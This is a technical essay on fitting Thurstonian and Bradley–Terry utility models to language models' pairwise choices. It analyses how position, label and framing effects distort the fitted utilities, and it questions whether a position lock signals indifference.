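# Random utility models and elicitation artifacts in language-model preferences: what the fit absorbs and what it mistakes for preference

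## How utilities are fitted to a language model's choices

Researchers who want to know what a language model prefers usually ask it to choose between two outcomes, accept only "A" or "B" as an answer, and repeat this forced choice over thousands of pairs. A statistical model then assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for the outcomes the language model tends to pick. Psychologists and economists have long fitted such models to human choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, February 2025) applied the method to the values of language models on a large scale, and later work on the subject starts from its procedure.

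In one of their own examples, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it preferred to receive $3,000 or a car. It answered "A" both when the money was option A and when the car was, so it chose the money once and the car once. This pattern is called a position lock. The model chooses the same slot in both orders, so the outcome it chooses changes when the outcomes are swapped.

Fitting a utility requires one verdict per pair, but GPT-4o gave two different answers to the $3,000 question, depending on which option came first. It may value the money and the car about equally. It may have a weak preference that is overridden by a tendency to choose the first option, or its answer "A" may carry no information about money and cars at all. The last reading seems too strong for this pair, because GPT-4o chose the money in both orders when the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both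 orders when they lowered it to $1,000. Getting a number for the $3,000 question still requires a rule for combining the two answers, and that rule assumes something about what the disagreement means.

### From preferences to numbers

Decision theory begins with a preference relation, in which x ≻ y means that an agent prefers x to y and x ~ y means that it is indifferent between them. The relation is complete if one of x ≻ y, y ≻ x or x ~ y holds for every pair, and transitive if x ≻ y and y ≻ z together imply x ≻ z. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences with both properties coherent. Coherent preferences over a finite set of outcomes always have a utility function U, which gives each outcome a real number such that U(x) > U(y) exactly when x ≻ y. Only the order of these numbers matters, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 for three outcomes describe the same preferences as utilities of 1, 50 and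 900.

A language model samples each answer from a probability distribution, so it may answer "A" to the same question seven times in ten. A random utility model accounts for this variation by giving each outcome a utility plus a random term and assuming that the language model chooses the outcome with the higher total. Choice rates then depend on the gap, Δ, between the two outcomes' utilities, with answers nearly unanimous when the gap is large and more evenly split when it is small. The rates therefore indicate how strong a preference is, which an ordering alone cannot show.

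The Thurstonian model, the one Mazeika and colleagues use, makes the randomness Gaussian. Each outcome o has a utility drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o), independently of the others. The difference between two such draws is itself normal, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The probability of choosing x is the probability that this difference comes out positive:

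P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If x has mean 1.0, y has mean 0.4, and both have variance 0.5, the denominator is 1 and the model predicts that x wins with probability Φ(0.6), or about 73%. If the variance of y rises to 3.5 and the means stay the same, the denominator becomes 2 and the prediction falls to Φ(0.3), or about 62%. Raising an outcome's variance thus moves the predictions for all its comparisons closer to an even split, even though its mean hasn't changed. If all outcomes have the same variance, the formula reduces to what *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) calls the classical Thurstone–Mosteller model.

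The Bradley–Terry model has no separate variances. Each outcome has a single utility, and the log-odds of choosing x over y equal the gap:

log( P(x ≻ y) / P(y ≻ x) ) = U(x) − U(y)

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) also gives the equivalent ratio form, in which each item has a positive strength α, equal to the exponential of its utility, and x beats y with probability α(x) / (α(x) + α(y)). For example, if x, y and z have strengths of 6, 2 and 1, then x beats y at odds of 3 to 1, or 75% of the time, and y beats z at 2 to 1, or 67%. Multiplying these odds gives 6 to 1 for x over z, so the model predicts that x wins 86% of the time, even without data on that pair. A test on new pairs can check such predictions.

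The two models differ in their noise distribution, which is Gumbel for Bradley–Terry and Gaussian for Thurstone–Mosteller (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, 2025). The zero point is arbitrary in both, because adding 5 to every utility leaves the differences between utilities unchanged. The Thurstonian model's unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every mean and standard deviation changes no prediction.

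A language model assigns a raw score, or logit, to every token (word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software samples from those scores with a temperature setting that controls how random the draw is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) proves that this sampling rule is exactly a random utility model, because adding independent Gumbel noise, scaled by the temperature, to each logit and taking the largest total gives the same probabilities. But the "utilities" in the proof belong to the tokens "A" and "B" in one particular prompt, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the logit of "A" depends only on the outcome it stands for. Buchanan and Foster treat that as a restriction to test, and in their experiments with investment portfolios, an option's position could change its measured value.

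### The procedure of Mazeika and colleagues

The study starts from 500 outcomes, each a short text about the state of the world. Examples include "You receive a kayak", an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth, and a group of AIs gaining citizenship in Japan. The main text reports preferences from 23 language models, 18 with openly available weights and 5 proprietary, while an appendix lists 33 models as the set used in most experiments. The prompt contains two outcomes presented as observations, the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and an instruction to reply with only "A" or "B".

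Mazeika and colleagues sample each prompt ten times at temperature 1, then swap the two outcomes and sample ten more times. They pool the counts from both orders into one proportion per pair. If x wins nine times in ten when listed first and five times in ten when listed second, the pair is recorded as 14 out of 20, or 70% for x. If the language model always answers "A", x wins all ten rounds in one order and none in the other, so the pair is recorded as 50%. A respondent that tossed a coin for each answer would, on average, produce the same 50%. Mazeika and colleagues defend averaging over the two orders by arguing that a language model may settle on one letter to express indifference.

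With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, far too many to ask about at twenty answers each. The researchers instead select pairs adaptively:

1. They draw a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears twice, collect the answers, and fit a first Thurstonian model.
2. Among the pairs not yet asked, they look for those in the lowest 10% by distance between fitted means and also in the lowest 20% by how often the two outcomes have appeared so far.
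3. They draw up to 500 of these pairs. If too few qualify, they loosen the thresholds, and they fill any remaining places at random.
4. They query the new pairs, refit the model on all the data, and return to the second step.

The default budget is 2N log₂ N pairs for N outcomes. For 500 outcomes, that is 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total, or roughly 36 comparisons per outcome. Mazeika and colleagues report that this selection reaches a higher accuracy than random sampling for the same number of queries. It also concentrates the questions on near-ties, where position matters most. Their examples of answers locked to one letter come from pairs on which the language model had no clear favourite, with GPT-4o often leaning toward "A" and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly toward "B". A survey of language models as judges, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026),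 also reports that position bias is most pronounced when the candidates are close in quality. So the fitting data probably contain a larger share of order-dependent answers than a random sample of pairs would.

The fit adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities are close to the observed proportions. For 500 outcomes, there are 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome. The means serve as the utilities, and "Utility Engineering" uses them to derive exchange rates, for instance between lives in different countries.

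### What a good fit is taken to show

The researchers test the fitted utilities on pairs that were not used in the fitting. They round the language model's answers for each pair to a hard label, the outcome it chose more often, and report the share of labels the fitted model predicts correctly as the held-out accuracy. Because of the rounding, a pair that split 11 to 9 counts as much as one that split 20 to 0. The fitted variances also don't affect which outcome is predicted to win, because Φ exceeds one half exactly when its argument is positive, so the predicted winner is always the outcome with the higher mean. Held-out accuracy therefore tests the order of the means but not the size of the gaps between them.

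Mazeika and colleagues infer from a high score that the preferences are coherent and reflect an underlying order over the outcomes. They find that accuracy rises with general capability, and that it has a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Preference cycles, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, become rarer as capability rises and fall below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. They conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense". Their argument is partly statistical, since unrelated answers over hundreds of outcomes would almost never form an approximate ranking by chance.

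The version that Mazeika and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025 keeps the procedure and documents it better. It states that each pair gets twenty answers, ten in each order, and that the held-out pairs are a random sample even though the fitting pairs are not. It also adds a baseline by fitting the same model to a simulated respondent that picks "A" or "B" with equal probability. Held-out accuracy was 50.3% for the baseline and 92.0% for GPT-4o. Average confidence, the mean share of answers that went to the more popular outcome of a pair, was 58.7% for the baseline and 90.3% for GPT-4o. The baseline's 58.7% is not a sign of hidden structure, because the more frequent side of a fair coin comes up in about that share of twenty tosses on average.

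The comparison shows that the fitting method does not produce coherence from coin tosses. It does not rule out effects of option order or wording, because neither affects a fair coin. A good score also does not establish that a single utility function is the right description. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open-weight models on four comparison tasks and in nearly all cases rejected the hypothesis of one utility scale with independent noise.

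### Order, label and framing effects

An order effect is a change in the choice caused by swapping the positions of the two options. In the question about the car, the first slot always carries the letter A, so the lock could come from the slot, the letter or both. Separating them requires a design that varies letter and position independently.

One such check appears in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how readily language models abandon their verdicts. Changing the order of the options within the question had an effect in 20 of 90 cells of the design, mostly with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, while changing which letter stood for which verdict had none. The shift was 12.9 percentage points toward the option listed last in forced choice, but 15.8 points toward the option listed first in open restatement. An order effect can reverse direction with the format of the answer, so one measured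 under one format may be a poor correction for another.

A label effect occurs when a language model favours an option's label, such as the letter "A", wherever it appears. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 language models of that period. They measured how much a model's success rate varied with the letter attached to the right answer, as a standard deviation across letters. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 points with the usual lettering. Shuffling the letters, so that B might come first and A third, left it at 5.1. Removing the letters and asking for the text of the answer cut it to 1.0. Because shuffling the letters barely reduced the variation and removing them eliminated most of it, they concluded that the letters were the main cause. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because removing the letters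 also changes the task from naming an option to writing one out. Some of the other models kept a marked position bias without letters. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found the reverse pattern in newer models, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, still describes the direction of option bias as disputed and only its magnitude as well established.

A utility fit with fixed lettering doesn't need to separate the effect of an outcome's letter from the effect of its slot. Across the two orders, each outcome appears once as "A, listed first" and once as "B, listed second", so letter and slot always change together. A single position term, κ, can represent the sum of the two effects, and *DIAL* (2026) adds a term of this kind to the Bradley–Terry model. The effects do need to be separated when someone changes the labels or wants to apply a correction to another prompt.

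A framing effect, the broadest of these terms, is any change in the choice caused by wording, labels, format or context that is not meant to alter what the question compares. A label effect is therefore one kind of framing effect. The survey on reward modeling describes experiments using comparative maths problems with objectively correct answers. When logically equivalent questions contained "more", "less" or "equal", the answers shifted toward whichever word the question used. Swapping the order of the options does not remove this effect, because the question's wording stays the same.

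Mazeika and colleagues use the phrase "framing effects" more loosely. They say they vary the order of the options "to account for framing effects" and describe their data as pooled over multiple framings, but their main procedure pools only the two orders of one fixed prompt. They change the wording, language and labels only in separate robustness checks, where they report high correlations between the resulting utilities. Chawla and colleagues build the variation into their data collection by presenting every pair in both orders under each of four wordings and replacing the fixed letters with randomly assigned identifiers. They can therefore recompute their statistics within a single wording and a single order.

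## What a noise term can absorb and what it cannot

Soon after *Utility Engineering* appeared, readers pointed out online that the order of the options sometimes influenced a language model's answer more than the options themselves did. One defender of the method replied that a Thurstonian model already accounts for this, because the variance it gives each outcome covers everything that makes the answers fluctuate, including the order of the options. The defender added that the variance shrinks as language models grow, and cited a chart in the paper.

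For each language model in the chart, Mazeika and colleagues compared its fitted utilities with those of the four models closest to it in MMLU score and plotted the average spread across the group. The spread falls with capability, which means that more capable models agree more with one another. This spread differs from the fitted variance σ², which describes a single model's answers. Five models could have identical utilities and still all answer "A" to every close question.

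The main argument doesn't depend on the chart, and part of it is correct. Some order effects would behave exactly like extra variance. The ones in the data may or may not, depending on how they vary from question to question.

### Sampling noise and order effects

The sampling rule, called softmax, draws token i with the following probability, where u is a token's logit and τ is the temperature:

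P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(u(j)/τ)

In the equivalent random utility model of Buchanan and Foster, the randomness comes from the Gumbel noise added to each logit. The difference between two Gumbel draws has a logistic distribution, so the log-odds of the two answers are

log( P(A) / P(B) ) = (u(A) − u(B)) / τ

The noise in this random utility model is therefore the sampling. The prompt alone determines the logits, at least in an open-weight model whose logits researchers can read. An order effect is a difference between the logits of two prompts, one with x first and one with y first. Sampling the same prompt ten more times produces ten new sets of Gumbel draws but doesn't change the order effect. So Buchanan and Foster put position bias in the systematic part of their regression, as a constant advantage for option A. When they fit logits directly, they attribute the remaining scatter to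 an imperfect utility formula, since reading logits involves no sampling.

Lowering the temperature reduces sampling noise but doesn't remove a bias toward one answer position. Suppose a language model favours x over y by 1 logit and the first slot, labelled "A", by 2. "A" then leads by 3 logits when x is first and by 1 when y is first. At temperature 1, the model picks x 95.3% of the time when x is first and 26.9% when y is first, for a pooled rate of 61.1%. At temperature 0.5, the two rates are 99.8% and 11.9%, and the pooled rate falls to 55.8%. Close to temperature zero, the model always answers "A", so the pooled rate is 50% and no longer shows the preference for x. Without the slot bias, lowering the temperature would make that preference clearer.

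Mazeika and colleagues varied the temperature for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the fitted means from different settings had correlations above 0.99. This is good evidence that decoding noise distorts the means little, but weak evidence about the effect of option order. Pooling keeps that effect in the data at every temperature, and a distortion that preserves the ranking of outcomes hardly lowers a correlation.

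### A random shift

The defender's argument holds exactly under one set of conditions. Suppose that each question adds a random amount to the utility difference between x and y, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance ω², regardless of what x and y are. The total difference is still normal, and the choice probability becomes

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y) + ω²) )

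A Thurstonian model without the shift gives the same probability if every outcome's variance rises by ω²/2. The means do not change. In the earlier example with means of 1.0 and 0.4 and variances of 0.5, a shift with variance 3 lowers the predicted rate for x from 73% to 62%, and the fit reproduces this by raising both variances to 2. (A Bradley–Terry model can only approximate the result, because the sum of logistic and normal noise is no longer logistic.)

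A noise term can absorb an elicitation artifact only if the shift it causes averages zero, is unrelated to the outcomes, and is drawn separately for each answer. These conditions are demanding, but random changes to spacing or punctuation, made afresh for every answer, might come close to meeting them.

A noise term cannot absorb a position effect when each pair is shown in a single order. In the examples from Mazeika and colleagues, each language model tends to favor the same letter across all its low-confidence pairs, so the shift does not average to zero. The shift also stays the same across all ten samples of a prompt. Even if its size varied randomly from pair to pair, the formula above would describe the average over many pairs and could be wrong for any particular one.

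Asking each pair in both orders means that an advantage of κ for the first slot adds κ to x's side of the comparison in half of the answers and subtracts κ in the other half. These shifts average zero and have a variance of κ², so order averaging makes a systematic effect resemble noise. But the shifts take only two values, whereas the Thurstonian model assumes normally distributed noise. The mismatch is trivial when κ is small compared with the other noise and serious when κ is large.

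### A constant position term

Write Λ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) for the logistic function. A Bradley–Terry model with a position term gives two choice rates for each pair:

P(x chosen, x first) = Λ(Δ + κ)

P(x chosen, x second) = Λ(Δ − κ)

*Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination*, a study of how people compare durations, uses a Gaussian version. Its formula adds a constant when the test stimulus comes first and subtracts it when the test stimulus comes second.

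Averaging the two rates does not change which outcome is ahead. Since Λ(Δ − κ) equals 1 − Λ(κ − Δ), the average is

½ + ½ [ Λ(κ + Δ) − Λ(κ − Δ) ]

Λ is increasing, so the bracket has the same sign as Δ and is zero when Δ is zero. The pooled rate for a pair is therefore above 50% for the outcome with the higher utility, and 50% for a true tie, however strong the position effect is.

The size of the gap does not survive. A Bradley–Terry fit to a single pair takes the log-odds of the pooled rate as the utility gap. With κ = 2, the results are:

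| True gap | x chosen when first | x chosen when second | Pooled rate | Fitted gap | Share of true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.611 | 0.45 | 45% |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.741 | 1.05 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.953 | 0.976 | 3.70 | 74% |

The general formula, in which cosh κ is the average of eᵏ and e⁻ᵏ with κ as the exponent, is

fitted gap = Δ − log( (1 + e^Δ cosh κ) / (e^Δ + cosh κ) )

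When the position term κ is 2, the fit keeps 42% of the true value for gaps close to zero (a fraction 1/cosh²(κ/2)), and very large gaps shrink by a fixed amount, log cosh κ, or 1.33. When κ is 0.5, gaps close to zero keep 94% of their size and very large gaps shrink by only 0.12. Both values of κ are realistic, since the imbalance that Buchanan and Foster measured between identical portfolios corresponds to a position term of roughly 0.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.9 for Llama 3.1 70B. The compression comes from averaging probabilities across the two orders, and anyone who keeps the rate for each order separate can undo it.

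If all gaps shrank in the same proportion, little would be lost, because only the unit of utility would change. But when gaps shrink unevenly, they no longer add up as the model requires. Suppose x, y and z have true utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The pooled data give a gap of 0.45 between x and y and another 0.45 between y and z, so the gap between x and z should be 0.90, but comparing them directly gives 1.05. No three utilities match all three results, so the fit can only approximate them.

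The extra parameters of the Thurstonian model don't solve this problem or save the defender's argument, because a variance can stand in for a large position term at one size of gap but not at all of them. Suppose the ordinary noise in a comparison has a standard deviation of 1, and κ is again 2. A true gap of 1 then produces a pooled rate of 57.9%. A Gaussian model with the correct gap matches this rate only if its standard deviation is 5.0. A true gap of 5 produces a pooled rate of 99.9%, which requires a standard deviation of only 1.6. Each outcome has both close and distant rivals but only one variance, so the fit must misstate some of the gaps, some of the choice rates, or both.

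The compromise depends on which pairs the researchers ask about. Suppose six outcomes have true utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the data contain only neighbouring pairs. Each step has a fitted size of 0.45, so the distance from bottom to top is 2.25. The fit then predicts that the top outcome beats the bottom one 90% of the time, whereas a direct comparison over both orders would give 98%. If the researchers add a seventh outcome, also with a true utility of 5, and compare it only with the bottom one, its fitted distance from the bottom is 3.70. The fit therefore places it 1.45 above the sixth outcome, although the two have the same true utility.

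Averaging therefore preserves the ranking within each directly compared pair, but not necessarily the ranking in the fitted utilities. This example is deliberately extreme. Mazeika and colleagues use each outcome in about 36 comparisons, and the overlap between them should dilute such errors. However, their adaptive selection favours near-ties, where compression is strongest.

The position effect can distort exchange rates between goods. Mazeika and colleagues calculate these rates by fitting a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utilities of different quantities N of each good, then finding the quantities at which two goods have equal utility. Multiplying all utilities by the same factor would leave these quantities unchanged, but in the table the position effect shrinks small differences by a larger proportion than large ones. Suppose one good leads another by 1 at equal quantities, and a hundredfold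 increase in either adds 5. One unit of the better good is then worth about 2.5 units of the other. If the fit reproduced the compressed values in the table, 0.45 and 3.70, the exchange rate would be about 1.75, and the language model would look more even-handed than it is. A different mix of comparisons could produce a different error.

### Shifts that travel with an outcome

Some effects follow an outcome from slot to slot. Suppose a language model tends to choose the longer text, whatever it describes. The outcome "You receive a fully furnished apartment in New York City" would then have an advantage over "You receive a horse" in both orders, beyond any interest in apartments. If s(x) and s(y) are the shifts attached to the two outcomes, the fitted model sees a gap of

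(μ(x) + s(x)) − (μ(y) + s(y))

in each order. The whole shift goes into the mean, one for one, and none of it into the variance. Order averaging leaves it untouched, and a good fit gives no warning, because such a shift is as consistent as a preference. No set of choices among the same outcomes can separate the two.

For example, people tend to see a vertical line as longer than a horizontal line of the same length. *Improving the estimation of psychometric functions in 2AFC discrimination tasks* (2011) discusses an earlier experiment in which observers compared such lines, with equal numbers of trials in each order. When the lines were the same length, observers judged the vertical one longer in 88% to 96% of trials. Balancing the order did not reduce this effect, because the illusion favours the vertical line in either order. The researchers could recognise the judgments as an illusion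 because they could measure the lines, but there is no independent measurement of an apartment's value to a language model.

### Unequal numbers of each order

The position advantage cancels within a pair only if both orders have equal weight. If x always comes first, its log-odds are Δ + κ, and the fit treats the entire position advantage as preference for x. If the imbalance is partial, the fit treats part of the advantage that way.

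Discarded answers can create such an imbalance even in a balanced design. A researcher may ask for ten answers in each order and keep only those that consist of "A" or "B". Suppose ten usable answers remain from the order with x first and five from the other. With κ = 2 and two outcomes of equal value, x would win about 63% of the pooled answers, giving a fitted gap of 0.52. If x were worse by 0.5, it would still win 57%. To correct for this, the researcher can average the two orders' win rates with equal weight instead of pooling the counts, provided each order has at least one usable answer.

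Some studies save money by asking each pair once, in a random order. Over 36 comparisons, an outcome would come first 18 times on average, with a standard deviation of 3. About 3% of outcomes would come first at least 24 times, the same two-to-one imbalance as in the example above. Chance would raise the fitted utilities of those outcomes and lower those of others.

In vision research, *Psychophysical Tests Do Not Identify Ocular Dominance Consistently* plots the responses of 40 observers separately for two positions of a stimulus. The curves for the two positions generally lay on opposite sides of the point at which the stimuli looked equal. Using one position alone would have misplaced that point substantially for many observers. According to the study, fitting one curve to the data from both positions would also have produced wrong estimates.

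### Pooled orders in psychophysics

Psychophysicists described this second error long before anyone fitted utilities to language models. In a typical experiment, an observer judges which of two tones lasts longer. The standard tone has a fixed length, and the test tone's length varies. Plotting how often the observer judges the test longer against the test's length gives an S-shaped curve, which is steeper for more sensitive observers. Sensitivity is usually measured by the difference limen, which is half the distance between the test lengths at which the curve reaches 25% and 75%. A smaller limen means greater sensitivity.

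Ulrich and Vorberg argued in 2009 that such data come from two curves, one for each order, which may differ in position, steepness or both. The pooled curve is their average. *Improving the estimation of psychometric functions in 2AFC discrimination tasks* reports their warning that fitting one curve to the pooled data may seriously contaminate the estimate of the difference limen. In the earlier example, with utility gaps in place of differences in length and κ = 2, each order's curve has a limen of 1.10, but their average has a limen of 2.07. An analyst who looked only at the pooled curve would conclude that the observer was about half as sensitive as the separate curves show.

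They solved this by splitting the data by order and fitting both curves at once, with the constraint that the curves average 50% when the test matches the standard. The difference limen is then calculated from the average of the two curves' inverse slopes. The constraint makes sense for tones that differ only in length, but not for the vertical and horizontal lines, where the 50% point occurs at unequal lengths. The 2011 paper therefore estimates the 50% point from the data, and the results of its own experiment with lines fitted this version but not the original.

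García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, write that "order effects make aggregated data uninterpretable". That is too strong when the position term is constant and each order appears equally often, because the pooled rate still shows which of two outcomes has the higher utility. The warning is fair for estimates of how far apart the utilities are.

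A constant term may be too simple. Ellinghaus, Bausenhart and colleagues (2024), in *Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement*, combined experiments that reported a separate difference limen for each order. On average, observers were more sensitive when the standard came first, with a standardised mean difference of −0.61 for comparisons of duration and −0.86 for other comparisons, such as loudness or brightness. Thurstone's model of comparison has difficulty explaining this, because a bias toward one position moves the psychometric curve sideways without changing its slope. Some researchers attribute the effect to faulty estimation of the limen, but Ellinghaus and colleagues consider that unlikely because the effect appears across studies with very different methods of analysis.

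These results come from people who compared successive stimuli with a recurring standard, so they may not carry over to language models. But one proposed explanation, unequal weighting of the two positions, is easy to apply to them. Suppose a model multiplied the utility of the first option by 1.2 and that of the second by 0.8. "A" would lead by 2 logits if both options had a utility of 5, and "B" would lead by 2 logits if both had a utility of −5. The position effect would then depend on how good or bad the options were, and no single κ could describe it.

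A model with an order effect may fit well and still estimate sensitivity wrongly. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* compares two explanations for the order effects in published detection experiments. In one, observers are biased toward one interval by the same amount on every trial. In the other, they have no such bias, but when undecided they guess one interval more often than the other. The two models fitted the data equally well but gave meaningfully different estimates of the observers' sensitivity.

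## Whether an order effect means indifference

Someone who answers "first" whenever two tones seem equally long will show an order effect, yet will judge clearly different tones correctly in either order. Mazeika and colleagues explain position locks in language models the same way in Appendix G of *Utility Engineering*. They argue that a model with no preference between two outcomes settles on one letter as a placeholder, so a lock indicates indifference. If so, order averaging is right to assign a locked pair 50%, but if a lock can also hide a preference, that 50% is an error that the fit carries into the utilities.

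### The argument of Appendix G

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some language models give the same letter in both orders, and even the most capable ones do so occasionally.
2. This happens on low-confidence pairs, and each language model tends to favour the same letter across all of them.
3. Utility models predict held-out choices markedly better when the data average over both orders, which turns every locked pair into a 50–50 split.
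4. The lock therefore expresses indifference and does not show that the language model lacks meaningful preferences.

The conclusion combines two claims. There is good evidence for the first, that a language model can lock on some pairs and still have meaningful preferences over most outcomes. The second, that the model is indifferent on the locked pairs, is much harder to establish.

Locks and low confidence are linked partly by definition. Mazeika and colleagues call a pair low-confidence when the language model does not choose one outcome with high probability across both orders. Every locked pair meets that definition, whatever the underlying preference, because each outcome is chosen 50% of the time when the two orders are pooled. Their chart shows that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tend to lock on such pairs instead of splitting their answers within each order, but it covers only five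 randomly chosen pairs per model. The shared direction of the locks is equally consistent with a placeholder and with a constant position term, κ.

Indifference is not the only explanation for better held-out accuracy either. Part of the gain may be arithmetic, but a language model with real preferences and a strong position bias would also show a genuine gain. Averaging over the two orders keeps that bias out of the ranking within each pair, so the utilities should predict other pairs better whether or not any pair is a tie.

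The example of GPT-4o and the car has the same ambiguity. GPT-4o chose the same position in both orders at $3,000 but not at $1,000 or $10,000, and Mazeika and colleagues infer that it is indifferent at $3,000.

Suppose instead that the first slot adds a constant κ and that GPT-4o values money logarithmically, the form Mazeika and colleagues fit when they calculate exchange rates. GPT-4o would then lock on every sum within a certain ratio of its break-even sum, the amount it values as much as the car. If $3,000 lies inside that range and $1,000 and $10,000 lie outside it, the break-even sum could be anywhere from about $1,730 to $5,480. If it were $5,000, GPT-4o would prefer the car to $3,000 and still answer "A" in both orders. The appendix at one point calls the lock a "lack of strong opinion", which is a weaker claim than indifference and fits the evidence better.

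### Locks in portfolio choices

A fairer test needs a measure of closeness that does not come from the pooled answers. Buchanan and Foster provide one. They asked twelve language models, seven open-weight and five proprietary, to choose between investment portfolios described only by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. They also presented each pair with the portfolios swapped between A and B.

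For the open-weight models, the logits of both letters are read directly. The A-minus-B logit gap in one presentation is the preference plus the position effect. Swapping the options reverses the sign of the preference but leaves the position effect unchanged. Half the sum of the two gaps gives the position effect, and half their difference gives the preference.

Buchanan and Foster then counted how often these seven models favoured the same slot in both presentations of a menu. In dominance menus, one portfolio was better on both return and risk. In trade-off menus, the portfolio with the higher return also had the higher risk. In iso-utility menus, the two portfolios had equal utility on the scale implied by the model's choices. Each model saw 180 pairs of presentations for each type of menu.

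| Menu type | Average strength of preference (logits) | Same slot in both presentations | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 6.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Trade-off | 4.2 | 14.0% | 4.4–20.0% |
| Iso-utility | 1.8 | 42.0% | 26.7–58.9% |

Position thus determines close choices but not clear ones, as Appendix G suggests. But a constant position term predicts the same pattern, since a model favours the same slot in both presentations whenever the position effect outweighs the preference. The 14% rate on trade-off menus contradicts the stronger claim in the paper's main text that the bias appears only when the portfolios are identical and so has no economic consequence. The portfolios in those menus differ, so a choice by slot changes what the investor gets.

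Menus that offer the same portfolio twice give better evidence for Appendix G's claim. A model has nothing to prefer between identical options, but nine of the twelve models still gave one letter more than 95% of the probability on average. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, at about 58 to 42.

The position effect is also larger on these menus than on ordinary ones. For Qwen 3 14B, the imbalance corresponds to a lead of about 7.7 logits for one letter, compared with an average position term of 1.4 on the menus that Buchanan and Foster used to estimate risk attitudes. For Gemma 4 31B, the lead is more than 10 logits, compared with 0.6. The difference is in this direction for all of the seven open-weight models except Gemma 2 9B. A special response to ties can explain this difference, which a constant position term cannot.

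The comparison is rough, because opposite position effects on different menus cancel in the averages but not in the figures for identical portfolios. Identical portfolios are also an unusual kind of tie, because their descriptions match word for word and a model could detect the tie without valuing anything. If a model values $3,000 and a car equally, it can't detect that tie from the wording of the question alone.

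These results support the claim that language models with no preference tend to lock. Appendix G relies on the converse, that a language model that locks has no preference, and the trade-off menus are evidence against it. Suppose a model favours A by 3 logits in one presentation and by 1 logit when the portfolios are swapped. It has locked, but it still prefers the portfolio that was A the first time by 1 logit, which is half the difference.

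The slot a model favours can change with the set of menus. On the original set, Qwen 3 8B had an average position term of 0.30 in favour of A. Buchanan and Foster then drew ten random sets from the same pool of portfolio pairs. The position term favoured B in all ten, with an average of 0.99.

### Preferences underneath a lock

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, looked for hidden preferences by changing the temperature. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B which of two paint colours was best for a child's room, and which of two CVs showed the stronger candidate. For each pair of colours, they collected 50 answers in each order at each temperature. Their classification compares temperature 0, at which a language model nearly always gives its likeliest answer, with temperature 1:

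- A preference is robust if the model chooses the same option in both orders at temperature 0 and chooses it more than half the time at temperature 1.
- A preference is fragile if the choice at temperature 0 depends on the order, but one option wins more than half of the pooled answers at temperature 1.
- The model is indifferent if the choice at temperature 0 depends on the order and the pooled answers at temperature 1 split evenly.

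The comparison works because a position bias can hide a preference completely near temperature 0 but only partly at temperature 1, as in the earlier example with a slot advantage of 2 logits.

At temperature 0, the models chose the same position at least 98% of the time in all 12 combinations of model and colour quality. At temperature 1, eight of the 12 combinations showed a statistically significant preference for one colour. Three of these had p-values below one in a million, which requires a split of about 75 to 25 in 100 answers. The four combinations without a significant preference could be ties or weak preferences, since a test on 100 answers would usually miss a true preference of 55% for one colour. The results for CVs were similar, and in one case a model chose one CV 1.5 times as often as the other.

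We cannot tell from this design how common such hidden preferences are, because Yin and colleagues selected pairs in which neither colour won consistently and tested three fairly small models. They conclude that order effects lead language models to choose inferior options. No independent standard ranks the colours, so "inferior" here means only that the same model chooses a colour less often at temperature 1.

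A defender of Appendix G could reasonably reply that a 60–40 preference is close enough to indifference for many purposes. That reply is less convincing for a 75–25 split, which implies a gap of 1.1 logits under a Bradley–Terry model, even before correcting for the compression that pooling causes.

Yin and colleagues also found that the favoured position depended on the quality of the options. GPT-4o-mini tended to choose the first colour in the two better tiers and the second in the two worse ones. Claude 3 Haiku favoured the first colour only in the best tier, and Llama 3 8B favoured it in all but the worst. Choices between CVs followed a similar pattern. If a model picked a position only as a placeholder for "no preference", there would be no obvious reason for that position to change with quality. Unequal weighting of positions, which researchers have proposed for human observers, would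 produce this pattern.

Sampling at temperature 1, as Mazeika and colleagues do, won't always reveal a preference hidden by a position effect. Suppose the first slot has an advantage of 6 logits and the language model favours x over y by 1. The model picks the first option 99.9% of the time when x is first and 99.3% of the time when y is first. With ten answers in each order, there is a 93% chance that all 20 go to the first slot and the pair looks like an exact tie. Without the position effect, the model would pick x 73% of the time. Researchers with access to the logits can recover this preference, but those who see only sampled answers would need far more than 20.

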